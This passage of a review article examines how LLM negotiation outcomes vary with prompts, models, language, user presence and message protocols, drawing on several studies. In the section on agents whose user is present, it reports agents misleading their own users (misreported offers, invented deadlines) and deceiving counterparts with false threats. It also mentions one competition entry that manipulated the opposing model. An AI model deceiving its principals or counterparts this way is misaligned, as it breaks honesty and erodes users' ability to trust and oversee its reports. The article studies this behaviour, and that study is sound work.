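| Requested by the second group | 51 | 58 | 60 |
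| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Alternative compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The second group vetoed the offer because it would have lost nine points, so the proposer's group received 41. The alternative compromise would have given the proposer's group 57 and left both other groups better off too.

Without help, the proposer put a mutually beneficial plan to the vote in six of the 60 games, compared with about 30 expected from picking plans at random. When Ali showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, it did so in 31. The payoffs were public and the proposer already knew it needed three yes votes, so it could have worked out these counts with simple arithmetic. It may also have just picked any plan marked "3", without reasoning about how the others would vote.

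The voters made almost no mistakes by comparison. They approved all 37 mutually beneficial plans across the two conditions, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. Someone who saw only the votes would blame that group for the failed deals, even though it had asked in every game for a plan that helped everyone.

Parties that meet repeatedly can also learn whom to believe. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five parties, one of them a hidden saboteur, negotiate 20 different projects in a row. A deal needs four of the five votes, so the saboteur can't block it alone. After each negotiation, the parties score how much they trust one another and carry only these scores into the next.

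The researchers isolated the effect of using trust by giving agents the same trust scores with and without advice on how to act on them. In groups of Grok 4.1 Fast agents with one hard bargainer among the honest parties, the advice raised the share of games that ended in agreement from 35.5–45% to 61.5–66%, depending on how the agents calculated trust. With random scores and the same advice, 55.5% of games ended in agreement, which wasn't significantly better than the 45.5% with no trust scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the hard bargainer more reliably than Grok when both used their own criteria, but it gained less from trust.

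Some honest agents rejected deals they could have accepted. They reasoned that the saboteur would vote no, so the proposal would fail however they voted. But a proposal could pass with one rejection, so their own vote was often what defeated it.

Results also depended on which model played the saboteur. Using their own criteria and the advice, honest agents correctly identified a Gemini saboteur in 96.6% to 98.8% of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89.2% to 96.0%. In groups with two hard bargainers, honest Grok agents reached agreement in 58.5% of games against a Gemini saboteur and 53.5% against a Grok saboteur, but that difference could be due to chance.

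## How results depend on instructions, roles and language

A model's score also depends on the wording of its prompt. The same model can reach different deals from the same payoff table when researchers describe its job differently. Some of those differences are reasonable, because a prompt can change the model's goal. In the worked example, deal Y gives A 90 points and B 50, while deal Z gives each of them 80. If A's only task is to collect points, it should prefer Y. If the prompt also tells A to count each of B's points as half a point of its own, Y is worth 115 to A and Z is worth 120, so A should prefer Z.

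Instructing a model to negotiate in Punjabi doesn't change its payoffs, information or permitted moves, so a model that simply pursued its payoffs would do about as well in Punjabi as in English. A large gap between the two would be an inconsistency, and the model's score would partly reflect the researchers' choice of language.

The effect of manner is harder to classify. Politeness doesn't change A's payoffs, but it can change what B does, so a polite A may earn more without being inconsistent. Any inconsistency would be B's, for accepting worse terms from a polite counterpart than from a rude one when its own payoff table is the same.

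### Warmth and dominance

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena, gives an early example of this. GPT-4 gave more away to a model that pretended to be desperate, raising that model's payoff by 20%. A counterpart that cares only about its own payoff should instead press harder, because someone who is desperate for a deal usually has a poor alternative.

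A competition at MIT tested manner on a much larger scale. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Entrants had five days to test their instructions on a lease and on the sale of a lamp. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any difference between agents came from the instructions or from chance. The agents all played one another, in about 120,000 negotiations. In one of the three scenarios, the sale of a chair, price was the only issue. The other two, a lease and a job offer, had several issues and room for trades.

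To score manner, the researchers had GPT-4.5 rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness, sympathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. GPT-4.5 also rated each prompt for dominance, meaning assertiveness, competitive tactics and a focus on one's own interests. One of the researchers independently rated some of the prompts as a check. Because a prompt can ask for both qualities, the researchers estimated the two effects together. They found no sign that combining warmth and dominance had any effect beyond their separate effects.

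The table shows the effects in the lease and job scenarios.

| | Warmer prompt | More dominant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | No clear effect |
| Own points, all games | More | No clear effect |
| Joint value, all games | More | No clear effect |
| Own points, agreed games | Fewer | More |
| Joint value, agreed games | No clear effect | Less |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | Higher | No clear effect |

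Warm agents also closed more deals over the chair and left their counterparts more satisfied. In the other two scenarios, they came out ahead because they reached agreement more often, even though their deals were slightly worse for them. Warmth would help little in a game where nearly every pair agrees anyway, as the newer models in AgenticPay and ContractSim mostly do.

If a pushy agent closes deals mainly with soft counterparts, its average terms in agreed games will look good partly because the average excludes tougher counterparts who refused a deal. The researchers also didn't assign warmth at random. An entrant who asked for a friendly tone may also have told the agent to avoid walking away, and that instruction could account for the extra deals. Adding the same friendly sentence to a random half of the prompts would separate the effect of tone from that of the other instruction.

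In the transcripts, the agents followed their instructions on tone. Agents with warmer prompts expressed gratitude far more often (a correlation of 0.67) and more often phrased proposals as possibilities. Agents with more dominant prompts hedged less and asked more direct questions.

The opposing agents gave the satisfaction scores by filling in a questionnaire that psychologists use with human negotiators. Their scores correlated moderately (0.54) with the ratings people gave in a separate part of the competition. An agent that will meet the same person again may therefore have a reason to be warm that isn't in its payoff table.

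The prompt with the best combined results had the agent write out its role and goals, the value of each item, its price limits, the counterpart's likely priorities and a plan before sending any message. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the competition. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for satisfying its counterpart. Another entry took a large share of the value by manipulating the opposing model, but its counterparts were among the least satisfied.

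All of this variation came from one model, GPT-4o-mini, so a benchmark that tested it with a single prompt could have placed it almost anywhere in that range. Its success rate in the six-party exercise similarly varied with the planning aids in the prompt. The competition gives a better idea of what the model can do with good instructions, but it required 253 people to write prompts.

### The model or the instructions?

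The competition used only one model, so it couldn't compare the effect of instructions with the effect of a better model. Two experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, varied both the instructions and the model. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let Claude trade their belongings for them in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals with no further human involvement.

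The researchers ran the same market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants later exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Repeated runs of this experiment let the researchers compare results for the same person or object with different models, though it wasn't strictly a negotiation game because nobody had a full payoff table. An Opus agent completed about two more deals than a Haiku agent. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median item cost $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with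 the same buyer and seller both times.

Instructions about how hard to bargain made no clear difference. Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to their colleagues, while others told them to start low and negotiate hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once the researchers accounted for those prices, the effect of aggression was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were no more likely to make a sale, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

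The adjustment separates instructions about what the client wants, such as an asking price, from instructions that are mostly about how the agent should behave, such as "negotiate hard." A higher asking price should change the outcome. But the two kinds overlap, because naming a high price is one way to negotiate hard, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect the researchers were looking for. They also assigned only the models at random, and participants chose their own instructions. With only 69 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of tone.

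The agents did take account of people's instructions about style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent played the part throughout. This agent, the buyer of the $65 bike, made a tearful appeal and offered $55 against an asking price of $75, and the two agents settled halfway. One dialogue is weak evidence, but pretended hardship doesn't seem to have influenced Opus the way it influenced GPT-4.

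People also had trouble telling when a weaker model had represented them. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. On a 7-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06. Without a payoff table, a client can't tell that another agent would have made a better deal.

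Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Claude agents then traded the books on their behalf. Each participant also ranked ten books, which gave the researchers an approximate payoff table that the agents hadn't seen.

After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books put 61% of pairs in the same order as its client's. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agents still had a poor idea of what their clients wanted. The researchers concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their clients.

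Most negotiation games give each agent its client's exact preferences, so the agent never has to work out what the client wants. Results from these games may therefore overstate how well an agent would serve a real person, because the best available deal according to a payoff table may not be the one that person wants.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, an agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did.

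That seems to contradict the MIT competition, where instructions alone separated the best agents from the worst. But the measured effect of each factor depends on how widely an experiment varies it. Opus and Haiku differ greatly in ability, while "be friendly" and "be tough" may be small changes to a long prompt. The winning MIT prompt gave the model a whole procedure for preparing, which is closer to a scaffold than to a choice of tone. GPT-4o-mini may also have benefited more from that procedure than a newer model would, since newer models often reason through a task without being told to. For someone choosing an agent today, these experiments suggest picking a capable model first, then spending time on telling it what one wants rather than how tough to sound.

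### The language of the negotiation

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model bargains differently in different languages. They paired GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all old models by now, in 4,320 games. They told some pairs to bargain only in Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi. The other pairs got no instruction about language and used English. The models mostly complied. A language-identification program recognised the requested language in 90% to 98% of turns, depending on the language and the game.

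The clearest effects came from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 units and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

| | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer to the responder | 43.3 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 38.0 |
| Proposals accepted | 93.1% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Proposer's average payoff | 62.1 | 58.6 | 59.4 | 63.3 |
| Responder's average payoff | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.0 | 33.4 |

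Proposers offered less in Punjabi than in any of the other languages. Responders accepted significantly fewer proposals in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and talks took longer in all three Indian languages. The effects on payoffs were smaller, and neither player's payoff differed significantly from English in any language. Out of 100 units, the two players together averaged 98.3 in English and 93.9 in Gujarati.

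In a price game with a buyer and a seller, language mattered even less. Pairs agreed at least 97% of the time in every language, and their split of the surplus did not differ significantly between languages. Negotiations took slightly longer in Punjabi (3.4 rounds) than in English (3.1).

These differences count as inconsistency because the rules and payoffs were the same in every language, but their cause is less certain. The prompt told the models to speak and bargain only in the given language, then added "Negotiate accordingly." A model could take that as a request to imitate a typical bargainer from Punjab or Gujarat. The English games had no such line, so differences from English could reflect the change of language, the change of persona, or both. An English prompt with the same line would have been a better baseline. The low offers in Punjabi are harder to explain this way, since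 the Hindi and Gujarati prompts used identical wording.

To check whether the exact phrasing mattered, the researchers repeated the ultimatum game with two paraphrases of the instruction and with a version written in the language being tested. First offers remained lower in Punjabi, averaging 37.4 to 41.1 across all the versions, compared with 41.4 to 46.4 in the other languages. The proposer's win rate in Punjabi was much less stable. It was 70.8% with one paraphrase and between 52.2% and 56.7% with the other versions. A researcher who used only that paraphrase might have reported a large first-mover advantage in Punjabi.

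Sinha and colleagues allowed the models only a short summary of their reasons, so their results can't show whether longer reasoning would reduce the differences. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning and language together by having models play three dialogue games against copies of themselves in English, German and Italian. Turning reasoning on improved GPT-5's performance by 31.4% but raised its cost by nearly 400%. Open-weight models usually reasoned in English even when negotiating in German or Italian, while the leading commercial models reasoned in the language of the conversation.

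A model can score higher with reasoning turned on without being inconsistent, because it has the same goal and more computation to pursue it, like a person given an extra hour to prepare. But if only one of two studies of "GPT-5" turned reasoning on, they may have tested systems that negotiate very differently.

### An agent whose user is present

In most of these experiments, the agent gets its instructions at the start and then negotiates alone, but people who use agents often check in, ask for changes and approve the final deal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, running 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models.

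Each model negotiated with a copy of itself. In the control condition, both agents had their users' preferences in their prompts. In the other condition, one agent had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who knew those preferences and talked to it privately. The agent consulted the user before the first offer, could ask more questions during the talks, and needed the user's consent to close a deal. The user couldn't see the conversation between the agents. If the agents ran out of turns, both parties got zero.

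The table shows how much the party with the user gained, averaged over the eight models.

| Game | What the parties settle | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | The price of one good | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | A split of $100 | +25.9% |
| Service Contract | An hourly rate and the length of the contract | +19.2% |
| Bike Sale | The price of a bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | The price of a used car | +1.4% |
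| CaSiNo | Packages of food, water and firewood | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Deal or No Deal | Books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

The average gain was 13.7%. In the price games, most of the gain probably came at the other party's expense. If two copies of a model would normally split the surplus evenly, a gain of 35.8% for one leaves the other with about a third of the surplus. The user brought no clear gain in the two games where the parties divide several kinds of item that they value differently. Pan and colleagues point out that bargaining harder isn't enough in those games, because the agent also has to find a trade that suits both sides. Tabacof and Joglekar saw the same difference when they trained sellers, whose improvement came mostly from the distributive terms.

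The agents did better because of what their users told them, not because they were being watched. When a passive user answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you," the gain disappeared (−0.3%). When the user took a full part in the first consultation and was passive afterwards, the gain was 7.0%, about half of the original.

That makes the higher payoff a reasonable response to new guidance. Help from a second capable model may also have contributed, since GPT-5.6 Terra was in effect advising every agent that had a user. The average gain was 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.6% when the agent was also GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which could be chance. A human user who knew less about bargaining might add much less, or might talk the agent into a worse deal.

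The agents with users also opened more aggressively, by 0.30 standard deviations on average, but the difference varied widely by game. In Deal or No Deal, their opening offers were 0.47 standard deviations less aggressive.

Agents also dealt dishonestly with their counterparts roughly twice as often when a user was present. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and looked for inaccurate statements about the negotiation, baseless claims of urgency, and promises about things outside the game. In one negotiation, an agent threatened to turn to other buyers, although the game had none. In another, an agent seeking work offered a lower hourly rate in return for guaranteed future work, which the rules didn't allow the parties to agree on.

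Agents also misled their own users in 14.3% of games. One reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. The 14.3% figure measures a risk of involving a user. It can't be compared with games that had no user to mislead, so it doesn't show that the agents had become less honest in general.

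The doubling of misinformation toward counterparts is better evidence of a change in behaviour. It persisted with the passive user and after the researchers allowed for conversation length. A user who only says "I'll leave it to you" gives the agent no reason to misinform anyone, so this effect counts as an inconsistency, and a more serious one than a slightly lower offer in Punjabi. It was also unrelated to how well the agent did, so a benchmark that scores only the final deal would miss it.

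Not all of these inaccurate statements were lies. For example, one agent said its counterpart had raised an offer by $1,000, when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. That could easily be a mistake, and an agent tracking two conversations may make more of them. Separating errors that helped the agent's side from errors that hurt it would better show whether presence makes agents more deceptive or just more confused.

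### Free conversation and fixed protocols

The rules for exchanging messages can also affect results. In most of these games, the agents write whatever they like. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* compared free-form messages with a structured protocol, which required every message to be a recognised type, such as an offer, a counteroffer or an acceptance. A third condition added a program that checked each message against the rules and repaired any that broke them before passing them on. The researchers ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models.

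With the structured protocol, both models reached agreement every time. In free conversation, one agreed in 29 of 30 trials (about 97%) and the other in 28 (93.3%), so the protocol's advantage could be due to chance. Simulations by Vaccaro and colleagues showed that their own competition typically needed 100 to 200 negotiations per agent before the same prompt would win it almost every time.

An earlier analysis had shown a much wider gap, but the program that read the free conversations had missed some of the agreements. The gap shrank when the researchers audited the transcripts. This mistake is easy to make in any comparison of formats, because measurement errors can make models seem to negotiate worse in prose than they do.

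These figures also count the inefficient half-and-half split in the study's two-goods game as a success. The checking program did make outcomes more consistent across trials with both models. That is useful to a company that deploys agents, though consistent outcomes can still be mediocre.

A structured protocol changes what the agents are allowed to do, so different results under different protocols aren't necessarily inconsistent. An agent that can't explain its priorities in words may have to reveal them through its offers, which is a different problem. Comparing protocols is still useful for deciding how to build a market. It could also show how much a model's performance depends on conversation, if the researchers compared the efficiency of the deals as well as their number. Structure isn't always enough for agents to succeed. When the researchers had three parties try to divide goods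 fairly, only 4.2% of the trials succeeded.

The study also included an auction in which each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays an amount set by the other bids, so bidding above or below one's true value can never help. With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other did so only once, although its other bids were close. Such small deviations rarely reduce a bidder's gain, because they change the result only when a rival's bid falls between the bid and the true value.
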